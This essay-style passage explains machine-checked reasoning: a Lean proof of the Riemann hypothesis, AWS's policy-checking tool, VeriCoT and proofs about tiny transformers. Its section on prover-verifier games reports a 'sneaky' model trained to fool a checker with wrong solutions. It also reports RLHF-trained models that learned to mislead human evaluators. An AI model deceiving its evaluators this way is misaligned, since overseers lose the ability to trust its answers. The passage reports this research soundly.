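On 29 November, Axiom Math announced a partial result on the extended Riemann hypothesis for two families of number fields. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Axiom Math's Lean code compiles but takes three results from the literature as axioms. Someone still has to compare those axioms with the published theorems.

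### Twenty-four working years

The proof is about as far from surveyable as any proof has been. At ten seconds a line, reading the seventeen million lines of the original code would take 170 million seconds, or about 47,000 hours. Someone who began on the day of the release and read for 2,000 hours a year would finish in 2050, roughly 24 years later. Ten seconds is long enough to read a line of Lean, but often not to work out why it follows from earlier lines, which may be in any of 175,187 files. A hundred people could divide the work and finish in about three months, but each would have read only about one per cent of the code.

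Accepting the theorem takes very little reading by comparison. The reader needs the definition above, the two theorems that identify `riemannZeta`, the list of three axioms, and the results of the checks. Someone who knows what a complex number is could work through these in an afternoon. For the generalized hypothesis, the reader also needs the definitions of Dirichlet characters and L-functions, which are in Mathlib too. The reader doesn't need to understand the rest of the archive.

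None of this reading helps anyone understand why the zeros lie on the line. For that, people need the ideas of the proof, which they have had to extract from the code.

### What people know about the argument

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide with links to the Lean source, divides the argument into a hard estimate about primes and a more familiar deduction from it. The deduction is easier to follow. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The guide considers the sum

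G(y) = Σ_{n ≤ y} Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where γ is about 0.577. The first part counts primes and their powers with certain weights, and the rest subtracts the amount that one would expect. A classical formula expresses the same quantity through the zeros ρ of zeta that are not at −2, −4, −6 and so on:

G(y) = log 2π + Σ_ρ y^ρ/(ρ(1 − ρ)) + a term that shrinks to 0

The size of y^ρ depends only on the real part of ρ. If every real part is 1/2, the sum over the zeros is never larger than about 0.046 √y. If some zero has real part 0.6, it contributes a term that grows like y^0.6, and by y = 10^50 that term has grown 100,000 times as much as √y has. A good enough upper bound on G would therefore rule out such a zero. An upper bound alone is sufficient because the term swings between positive and negative values as y increases, so it would eventually exceed the bound. The zeros are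 symmetrical about the line, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. Ruling out zeros to the right of the line therefore also rules out zeros to the left.

The Lean proof bounds positive combinations of sums like G, rather than G itself. For every small ε and arbitrarily large values of Y, it bounds these combinations by x^(1/2 + 9ε) at every x from Y to Y^(3/2). Kernels have separately checked the proof that such bounds imply the hypothesis. That proof takes the bounds as an explicit assumption, so a reader can study this part without knowing how to get them.

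The estimate derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. He bounded the number of points by constructing a polynomial that has a zero of multiplicity m at each of them. A non-zero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so there can be at most D/m points. The argument uses derivatives to show that the multiplicities are high, and whole numbers don't have derivatives.

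Alpöge's note describes a substitute, a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one automorphic form (a highly symmetric function) into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

According to Root.cz, Rubinstein's analysis finds that the proof centres on a conflict between divisibility and size. Its objects must be divisible by a lot, but they cannot be very large. A much older argument about primes works the same way. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20. This number is divisible by 11, 13, 17 and 19, so their product, 46,189, cannot be larger than 184,756. The same reasoning shows that the product of the primes between n and 2n is always below 4^n. This gives an upper bound on how many primes there are, but the bound is far too weak to bear on the hypothesis.

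### A true theorem without an explanation

Alpöge admits that he doesn't understand all of his proof. He wrote that he was publishing it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In a footnote, he warned that his account of Claude's contributions, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports the footnote and says that he intends to write the argument up properly.

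Some mathematicians thought he should have done that first. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their comments from several newspapers and magazines. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of Montreal said an intelligible exposition should have come before the announcement. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about why something is true, and that the code doesn't explain that at all.

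James Maynard of Oxford said he was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) was amazed, but repeated what he tells his students, that understanding is the goal. Terence Tao had explained in a March interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. Alpöge's proof may well contain such a link, but a kernel can confirm the proof without showing anyone where the link is.

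Conrad and Granville have a fair point about what an author owes his readers, since Alpöge left strangers to explain the proof with almost no comments to guide them. But their objection does not affect whether the theorem is true. Waiting would also have kept outsiders from starting to check, shorten and explain the proof until he was ready.

People have to treat a proof in ordinary prose differently, as another event of the same day shows. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft, written without AI, in which Alessandro Masullo also claims to prove the generalized hypothesis. Conrad had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had told him they had found problems with the help of AI models. Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. No one could run a program to settle whether those problems are fatal,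 so specialists will have to work through the text.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one of "historic significance" but said that the institute had written its rules before the age of AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The conditions are the same as for the Navier–Stokes prize, including two years in print. A note and a code archive on a personal website are unlikely to count as publication, so the two years have probably not begun.

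Other mathematicians are already using the result. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026), a paper on the zeros of these functions, cites three of Alpöge's theorems by their Lean names, from a specific version of the file, and also cites Sutherland's logs. People will probably use similar citations for other theorems that have no paper.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The length of the original was a poor guide to the difficulty of the argument. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of it. The rest builds tools for that argument, including much established mathematics that Mathlib did not yet include. The volunteers tried to shrink the archive by deleting everything the main theorems don't use, but this removed at most about 8 per cent, and they never got the trimmed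 version to compile.

On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a complete rewrite. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code and the readable edition about 300,000, and both prove the same five theorems. Sernau described the method only roughly. He expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then packed it up again. This exposed repetitions that had been hidden across different files. Some parts needed new arguments, and one removed everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an unsolved problem about certain number systems.

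Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition on 26 November. Comparator confirmed that its five statements match the originals, and six kernels accepted the proof in a five-hour run. Rubinstein ran the checks without comparator's sandbox because his computers did not allow it, but Sutherland ran the same checks in a sandbox and got the same result. The reviewers did not have to compare the new argument with the old one, because any proof of the same statements is enough.

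One person could now finish reading the whole proof. At ten seconds a line, the compact edition takes about 211 hours, or a little over five working weeks, and the readable one takes about five months. Both figures leave out the parts of Mathlib that the reader would have to learn. Shorter code also tends to be denser, so ten seconds a line is even less realistic here than for the original. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and ITHome notes that no mathematician had yet read the proof through.

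### Explaining the proof afterwards

Rubinstein published a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates, which it proves from the published literature. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses and does not fully prove any of them, so someone who reads all 265 pages still has to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part. Root.cz mentions two longer expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems also wrote much of these, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

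These texts bring back the problem that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Torres observes that Alpöge avoided it by not publishing a written proof, so there was no prose that could differ from the Lean code. People and AI systems translating the code into prose can now make mistakes that no kernel will catch. Such a mistake would not count against the theorem, but it could mislead someone who wants to reuse the method. Linking each step to the Lean source, as the illustrated guide does, at least lets readers look up the version that the kernels accepted.

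A more systematic approach would be to find a proof that people already understand and measure how far the new one is from it. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) tests 19 such measures. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so by its standard the distance is always zero. Comparing the text of two proofs isn't much better, because it doesn't distinguish a rewording from a new argument. The measures that worked best compare what the proofs depend on. For example, if one proof uses 100 lemmas and another uses 80, with 60 in common, the two use 120 different lemmas in total, so their similarity is 60/120, or 0.5.

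Nikolaou's main test was the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid proved it by multiplying the primes in any finite list and adding 1, which gives a number whose prime factors are not on the list. Christian Goldbach used the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, no two of which have a common factor. Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof uses topology, the study of continuity and shape. When the proofs are compared by what they depend on, Goldbach's is closer to Euclid's than Furstenberg's is, and most mathematicians would agree.

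But proofs can also be run as programs. Given the list 2, 3, 5, Euclid's proof computes 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31 and returns 31, a prime missing from the list. Furstenberg's proof returns the same prime as Euclid's on every list, even though the two proofs share almost no vocabulary. Goldbach's proof looks for its missing prime among 3, 5, 17 and 257. Two proofs can therefore be similar in one respect and very different in another, and Nikolaou recommends reporting several measures side by side.

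Nikolaou suggests explaining a machine's proof by comparing it with the most similar human proof. The human argument explains the parts that match, and people can then focus on the parts that differ. Comparing the two versions of the Riemann proof this way could already show which parts Sernau and Claude only repackaged and which they replaced. Connecting the proof to something people understand is harder, because the hypothesis has no accepted human proof, and the natural candidate for comparison, Stepanov's, proves a different theorem. In Nikolaou's tests, the average similarity by dependencies was 0.58 for proofs of the same theorem and 0.50 otherwise, and the closest matches between proofs of different theorems shared a style of writing rather than an idea. He proposes searching instead for the most specific pattern that two proofs share. If that works on proofs of this size, it might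 show how much of Stepanov's argument remains in Alpöge's.

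## Checking everyday reasoning against written rules

A reader of the Riemann proof could rely on a definition that number theorists had already vetted, but most questions people ask a language model are not covered by a vetted theory. When a passenger asks an airline's chatbot about a refund, for example, the answer should follow from the airline's policy. That policy is written in English, so somebody has to translate it into formal logic before a program can check the answer.

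Inference Web, which Deborah McGuinness and Paulo Pinheiro da Silva of Stanford University built in the early 2000s, avoided this step. It attached proofs to answers that programs derived from ontologies, which are shared formal vocabularies with axioms about how their terms are related. Programs saved their proofs in a common format, with links to a registry of sources, inference rules and reasoning engines. A user who doubted an answer could open the proof in a browser and trace each step back to its source. This worked because people had written the ontologies in formal language, whereas most organizations keep their rules in ordinary documents.

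### How Amazon's checks work

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses language models to do the translation. Its Automated Reasoning checks are part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for companies that run chatbots. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the method. The company prepares each policy once:

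1. A language model reads the document in pieces. It writes variables, each with a type and an English description, and rules that connect them. For example, "if isLowSeason, then admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee".
2. A program joins the pieces and merges variables whose descriptions mean much the same.
3. Somebody who knows the policy can review the rules, test them and save a fixed version.

Then, for every answer the chatbot gives:

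4. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P, the facts of the case, and a conclusion C.
5. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, compares the translations. By default all three must agree in meaning. Otherwise the result is "translation ambiguous".
6. The solver looks for a case that fits the rules and P in which C is true, and for another in which C is false.

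| Case with C true? | Case with C false? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | valid |
| no | yes | invalid |
| yes | yes | satisfiable (undetermined) |
| no | no | impossible: the premises contradict the rules |

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but then pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half the fee with credits. Each credit is worth $1 and costs 60 cents, and credits are sold in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25 per cent off. Tax adds 10 per cent to whatever the visitor spends.

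A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. Without credits, the answer is right, because the fee is 37.50 × 0.6 + 10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax. But the solver finds a case where the visitor uses 15 credits, which cost $9 and cover $15 of the fee. The fee rises to 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125, but the visitor spends 9 + 23.125 = $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, and can afford the visit. Because the chatbot's answer is right in one case and wrong in the other, the result is "satisfiable", and the solver returns both cases. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, classified the answer as valid.

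For a valid answer, the system returns the supporting rules, which An and colleagues note are enough for someone to confirm the result with a theorem prover. A user who skips this check is trusting the solver, since no small checker has examined a proof. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the system reports its findings but doesn't block answers. Software run by the company using the system decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

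### A refund rule with an exception

An and colleagues tried the system on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. Near the beginning, the policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists exceptions, and passengers who were denied boarding do get a refund. Write O for "the flight operated", T for "the passenger travelled", D for "the airline denied boarding", and R for "the passenger is entitled to a refund". The language model extracted two rules:

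O ∧ not T ⇒ not R

D ⇒ R

Each is a fair translation of its own sentence. Together they imply that a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated is both entitled and not entitled to a refund. No such passenger can exist under these rules, so the solver returns "impossible" even for the correct answer, "Yes, you are eligible".

This failure is at least visible, and An and colleagues found that "impossible" consistently pointed to rules that needed revision. Suppose instead that the model misses the exception and extracts only the first rule. The chatbot tells the passenger, "No, you are not entitled to a refund, because you did not travel." The premises are O ∧ not T ∧ D, and the conclusion is not R. Under the first rule, O and not T are enough to imply not R, so the solver finds no case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The system therefore labels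 the wrong answer valid and can cite a real sentence of the policy to support it.

The repair is to put the exception into the general rule:

O ∧ not T ∧ not D ⇒ not R

| Extracted theory | "Yes, you get a refund" | "No, you don't" |
|---|---|---|
| general rule only | invalid | **valid** |
| both rules as written | impossible | impossible |
| exception built into the general rule | valid | invalid |

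Having three models translate the answer doesn't solve the problem in the first row, because all three use the variables of the extracted theory. If the theory has no variable for denied boarding, all three will leave that fact out, and their translations will match and get full confidence. AWS's documentation warns of a similar case, in which a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim that they can hand in homework late. The system may judge the claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

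Legal drafters routinely state a general rule and put the exceptions elsewhere, so this problem will come up often. Catala, a programming language for statutes, has built-in support for general rules with exceptions, but someone has to translate the statute into Catala first.

### What the 99 per cent measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The company repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, report 99.4 per cent in their paper, but for a measure they call soundness:

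soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

The evaluation used 377 correct answers from a public set of questions about 59 documents, whose answers had been labelled by people. It also included 186 answers that should not pass, most of them made by removing a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory conditions. Each of the 563 cases was run three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

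| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| answer is correct | 169 | 962 |
| answer should not pass | 10 | 548 |

The 99.4 per cent figure reflects ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions. A system that approved nothing would score 100 per cent on this measure. The checks recognized only 169 of 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9 per cent, and their accuracy in the usual sense was 42.4 per cent of all decisions. About one in eighteen of the 179 approvals was wrong. If the advertised figure refers to soundness, "accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a misleading name for it, because the checks missed most correct responses.

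An and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a company whose chatbot handles thousands of conversations a day wants to know how often it will approve something false, and can send a rejected answer back for revision or to a member of staff. This makes sense where a wrong approval does much more harm than a delay. But the researchers also tested a much simpler method, in which language models judge the answer three times and have to agree. It approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so 92.4 per cent of its approvals were right, against 94.4 per cent for the logical checks. The logical checks approved fewer wrong answers mainly because they approved less than half as many answers overall.

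Nobody had corrected the extracted rules in that test. One of the researchers' case studies used 62 test questions to compare the rules for the Ryanair policy before and after several hours of human revision. The share of correct answers that passed rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. Only about a third of the questions had not been used in the revision, so the result is encouraging but small. Chatbots can also use the system's feedback to rewrite their answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers rated valid rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three rounds of rewriting, though the system itself produced the ratings.

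Outside tests are scarce. *The cure?* (2025), by the consultancy tecRacer, reports trying the checks on an invented insurer whose policies cover at most 50 zombies per incident. tecRacer asked whether basic insurance covers 51 zombies and submitted the correct answer, that it does not. The checks returned "valid" in one run and "translation ambiguous" in another. tecRacer describes the data as identical, but the printed questions differ by one mistyped word, "held" for "hold". Either way, something irrelevant to the insurance changed the result. A few questions are too small a sample to confirm or refute a figure of 99 per cent.

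### VeriCoT and the premises behind each step

A chatbot's answer can be right even when its reasoning is wrong. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It translates each step in turn into a formula and uses a solver to check it against the statements already established. If those statements imply the step, it passes. If they contradict it, the system reports a contradiction. If they do neither, a language model proposes a premise from the question, the source document or common sense that would make the step follow. The system adds the premise if it is consistent with the earlier statements and sufficient for the step. Otherwise, it reports the step as ungrounded. It also reports steps it cannot translate.

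In one example, a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, Bob. The model infers that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 and therefore qualifies. The document doesn't connect ages with birth years, so the system adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. It takes the benefits rule from the document, and the conclusion follows. The user receives a short list of premises, each labelled with its source, and can accept the reasoning by accepting the premises.

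Feng and colleagues are mistaken when they add that this premise would contradict "Charlie is at most 15" if the model had written that. The premise only gives an upper limit of 18, and a child of 12 satisfies both statements. To get a contradiction, the system would also need a premise that a person's age is at least the year minus the year of birth minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17. Without that lower limit, the system should classify the step as ungrounded. It would still reject the step, but the mistake shows how easily people who design such systems can misjudge what a one-line formula implies.

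The VeriCoT paper reports tests on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions of American tax law (SARA), using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the translation. The last column below is calculated from the paper's published rates.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
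| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing is strong evidence of a right answer in the puzzles, where the text already reads like a list of rules. It is much weaker evidence for a biomedical answer, which is only about four percentage points more likely to be right if the chain passed. The most common failure was an ungrounded step. When the researchers showed the model its errors and let it revise its reasoning, the pass rates rose to 60.1, 33.4 and 25.2 per cent, while accuracy among the answers that passed stayed within about four points of the earlier figures.

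A right answer doesn't show that the premises are true, and VeriCoT looks for premises that would make a step follow. If a chain of thought concludes that a passenger who was denied boarding should not get a refund, the system could cite the policy's general rule as its premise and pass the step. A second language model therefore judges the premises, and it found 83.9 per cent of the common-sense premises acceptable on the tax questions. Feng and colleagues state that their method cannot guarantee that the premises or the original reasoning are correct. Its main benefit is that a person who knows the exceptions can see which premise to reject. In *FoVer*, Pei, Du and Jin also translate reasoning into logic and check it with a solver.

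### Proof sketches and patent claims

*ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) is designed to spare the language model from writing out every detail of a proof. The model writes a sketch that names the method for each step, such as splitting into cases or induction, and leaves gaps. A small kernel turns every step into exact statements to prove. For example, if the sketch splits on a condition c, the kernel requires one proof that assumes c and another that assumes not c. The kernel proves some of these statements itself. Outside solvers handle others, but each must return a certificate that a trusted checker accepts. If a step fails, the model rewrites only that step.

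This arrangement is stricter than Amazon's or VeriCoT's, because an untrusted solver has to justify its result. But ProofSketcher starts from a statement that is already formal, so it skips translating ordinary language, the step that goes wrong with refund policies. Kommuru and colleagues report that it solved 92.2 per cent of the miniF2F problems, against 88.9 per cent for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The comparison needs independent confirmation, because they describe their logic as first-order logic that can include linear arithmetic on whole numbers, while many miniF2F problems involve real numbers and products of unknowns.

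In *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, George Koomullil (2026) of the company Ascendr describes a pipeline for comparing products with patent claims. A patent claim lists the features, called limitations, that define an invention, and a product infringes the claim only if it has all of them. Machine learning splits the claim into connected parts and scores from 0 to 1 how well a product's documents match each part. Lean then computes a weighted average of these scores, called the coverage, and produces a certificate that the calculation is correct.

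Koomullil compares the formal part to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures someone enters. If the model gives 0.9 to a feature the product lacks, the certificate is still valid. The choice of what to calculate matters too. With fifteen equally weighted parts that don't depend on one another, a product that fully matches fourteen and lacks the last has 93 per cent coverage, but it does not literally infringe because the missing feature is required.

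He is unusually careful to separate, in a table, the results that Lean has checked from those supported only by informal arguments. The latter include most of the theorems about his algorithms other than the coverage calculation. The demonstration uses an invented claim for a memory module, so there is no court decision to compare it with.

### Who can audit the extracted rules

Many more people can audit written rules than advanced mathematics. A refund clerk, for example, knows whether passengers who were denied boarding get their money back, but can't judge a proof about the zeros of the zeta function. AWS lets people read each rule in structured English ("if … then …"). A program produces this text from fixed templates so that no language model can introduce further errors.

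Length is one obstacle. When An and colleagues ran a 274-page document through the system, it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. At one minute per rule, an expert would need about 24 hours to read them all once. Reading the rules one at a time would not reveal every conflict, since each of the two refund rules looks right on its own.

Better summaries can help people review formal rules. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes a tool for checking policies that determine who may use which resources in a cloud system. The tool computes which requests a policy allows and describes them in readable form, so reviewers don't have to work out how the rules combine. In a user study, people reviewing changes to a policy got 39 per cent of the hardest task right without the tool and 93 per cent with it.

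Experts can also test the rules on examples. AWS's system can use the solver to generate test cases, and experts judge whether each should be possible. An expert will object to a case in which a passenger is denied boarding and gets no refund, but the solver can generate that case only if the theory has a variable for denied boarding. Otherwise, somebody has to think of the missing exception or find it by comparing the rules with the document. AWS also produces a fidelity report, which scores how much of the document the rules cover and links each rule to its source. An exception that no rule mentions might appear there as a gap.

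Agreement on a few outcomes is weak evidence that a translation is right. For example, "x > 5" and "x < 5" both have solutions, so a test that only checks whether a solution exists can't distinguish them. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) examined 950 translations by language models and found 260 that gave the same verdict as a reference translation without being equivalent to it. They trained a model to detect such cases from the original text and the translation alone. Given one equivalent and one faulty translation, it ranks the equivalent one higher about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the best simpler method, a vote among five samples. However, the detector learned from reference translations, so it also learned any errors in how they represent the text.

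Similar limits apply to systems that check an agent's actions against a policy. For example, the guarantees in *LeanGuard* (2026) hold relative to its formal specification and trusted inputs. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that rules that always give the same result can still be wrong, and recommends testing them on scenarios that other people have written.

Sometimes the text has no definite meaning. Ryanair's policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes those who took the flight anyway. The policy also doesn't cover a death on the day of travel, as opposed to before it. The park's policy says that seniors "qualify" for a discount but not whether they can decline it. The senior with 15 credits would want to decline, because the discount saves $9.38 but comes with a $10 processing fee.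 Declining would bring the total down to $34.65.

Formalizing an ambiguous policy means choosing one reading. A language model often makes this choice without flagging it, and the solver then applies that reading as the rule. An expert who notices can ask the policy's owner to decide, and then correct the document too, so that customers and the checker use the same rule.

*interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which language models write a checking program for every rule. In one of its examples, an online shop must refund cancelled orders only to the original payment source, which a program can check. Another example, "respond as soon as possible", has no fixed test, and replacing it with "respond within two hours" would create a new rule.

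### Training models to write solutions that people can check

All these systems translate the reasoning into logic so that a machine can check it. In July 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make ordinary-language solutions easier for people to check (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*).

The researchers used school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It earned a reward in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The researchers then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process. The verifier got better at spotting tricks, so the helpful prover had to write more clearly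 to convince it.

People with little time per problem also judged the solutions. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer as on solutions from less heavily trained models. But during the prover-verifier training, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only the small verifier. This training improved the number of correct answers by only about half as much as training for correctness alone.

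People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. A model that learns what convinces a checker can use it to explain a correct solution or to disguise a wrong one, and a reader who sees one polished solution doesn't know which role produced it. The method also needs training problems with known answers, which vague refund policies don't provide.

Later work confirms that the danger extends to models that weren't trained to deceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval in the ordinary way and gave evaluators three to ten minutes per item. The models became more convincing but not more correct. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming tasks.

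*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of correct answers by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other rewrites its solutions so that a weaker checker can follow them, while keeping the answers. The version people read may then differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, as with the written proofs that accompany Lean code. A reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right can still check the rewritten solution.

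## Proofs about a neural network's own behaviour

A rewritten solution can be correct and easy to follow even if the network reached its answer in some other way. To find out what the network itself does, people can try to prove a theorem about it. Apart from rounding, a trained network is already a mathematical object, unlike a chip, because it consists of weights and a fixed procedure for turning inputs into outputs. The theory behind the proof is made up of the weights, the procedure and a formal description of the task. Such a theorem shows how often the network's outputs are right, whereas a cryptographic proof of inference shows which weights produced an output.

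In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved such theorems about very small networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. They wanted to see whether knowing the algorithm shortens the proofs.

### The largest of four numbers

They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models answer 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences correctly. The theorem about each model has the form

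(share of all 64⁴ sequences that the model answers correctly) ≥ b

The proof that a model's accuracy is at least b has two parts. A program C computes b from the weights, and a mathematical argument Q shows that C never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Because Q is short and the same for every model, the length of the proof is roughly the number of steps that C takes.

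The simplest C runs the model on all 16,777,216 sequences. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. For sequences of 20 numbers, it would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

### What the attention head does

Each model has one attention head, which scores the numbers in the sequence, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and passes on a weighted average. The scores depend almost entirely on each number's size. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share, relative to the others, by about 3.4 on average. For the sequence 10, 12, 9, 13, the shares are roughly 2, 22, 0.5 and 76 per cent. The output circuit supports each possible answer in proportion to these shares, so 13 gets the most support.

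Other parts of the network contribute little. When the researchers removed the part of attention that depends on a number's position, average accuracy rose from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. The last number also slightly affects the output through a direct path that bypasses the attention head. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small.

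### From four numbers to three, and then two

A shorter proof uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. Take the sequence 5, 20, 60, 33 and the wrong answer 20. For each number t in the sequence, let g(t) be its attention weight times the amount by which it favours the answer 20 over the answer 60. Leaving aside position and the direct path, the model prefers 20 only if

g(5) + g(20) + g(60) + g(33) > 0

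If g(5) is the larger of the first two terms, the sum is at most 2g(5) + g(60) + g(33), which is the sum for 5, 5, 60, 33. If g(20) is larger, the sum is at most the sum for 20, 20, 60, 33. A model that answers both sequences correctly therefore can't output 20 for the original one, and the same argument rules out every other wrong answer.

So C only has to consider sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the worst order each time. This takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent. For sequences of 20 numbers, the same method proves 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

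To consider only two numbers at a time, C must use more of the explanation. The model gives small numbers little attention, so C can assume that the most harmful of them is present and often still show that the model outputs the largest number. This works when the largest number exceeds the others by a large enough margin, typically between 1 and 5. An untrusted search can find the margin required in each case, because C checks it. C counts sequences with a smaller margin as errors.

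Some of the loss comes from bounding parts of the network separately. C may use one value for the last number in a sequence when it bounds the head and a different value when it bounds the direct path, although the sequence has only one last number. The same problem arose in Flyspeck's example of x − arctan x. The researchers reduced this loss by substituting the average for a quantity that barely varies, then bounding only the deviations from that average. Without this step, the bound falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

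| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| two at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| two at a time, with cheaper bounds on attention and the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

The last column is the researchers' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. A brute-force proof treats each of the 64 possible answers to each of the 64⁴ sequences as a separate fact, which makes 2³⁰, or about a billion, facts. A proof that uses the network's structure involves fewer separate facts.

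### Shorter proofs and understanding

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the two-number method. They concluded that shorter proofs both require and provide understanding. The first claim is well supported. For example, they found no efficient way to bound the output circuit and had to multiply out its matrices in full. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the circuit copies 64 numbers through only 32 dimensions.

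Shorter proofs tend to give weaker bounds because they simplify the network more. But among proofs of the same type, the bounds were stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely. For one type of proof, the fit accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds.

There is less evidence that the proofs help people understand the network. In one case, the researchers replaced the direct path's effect with its average over all possible last numbers. The bound hardly changed, which showed that the direct path barely depends on the last number. This is a small finding, and the researchers acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The two-number variants also take about the same number of operations at this network size and would differ much only in larger networks, so the measured link between length and understanding comes mostly from the large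 differences between the first three rows.

### When small errors add up

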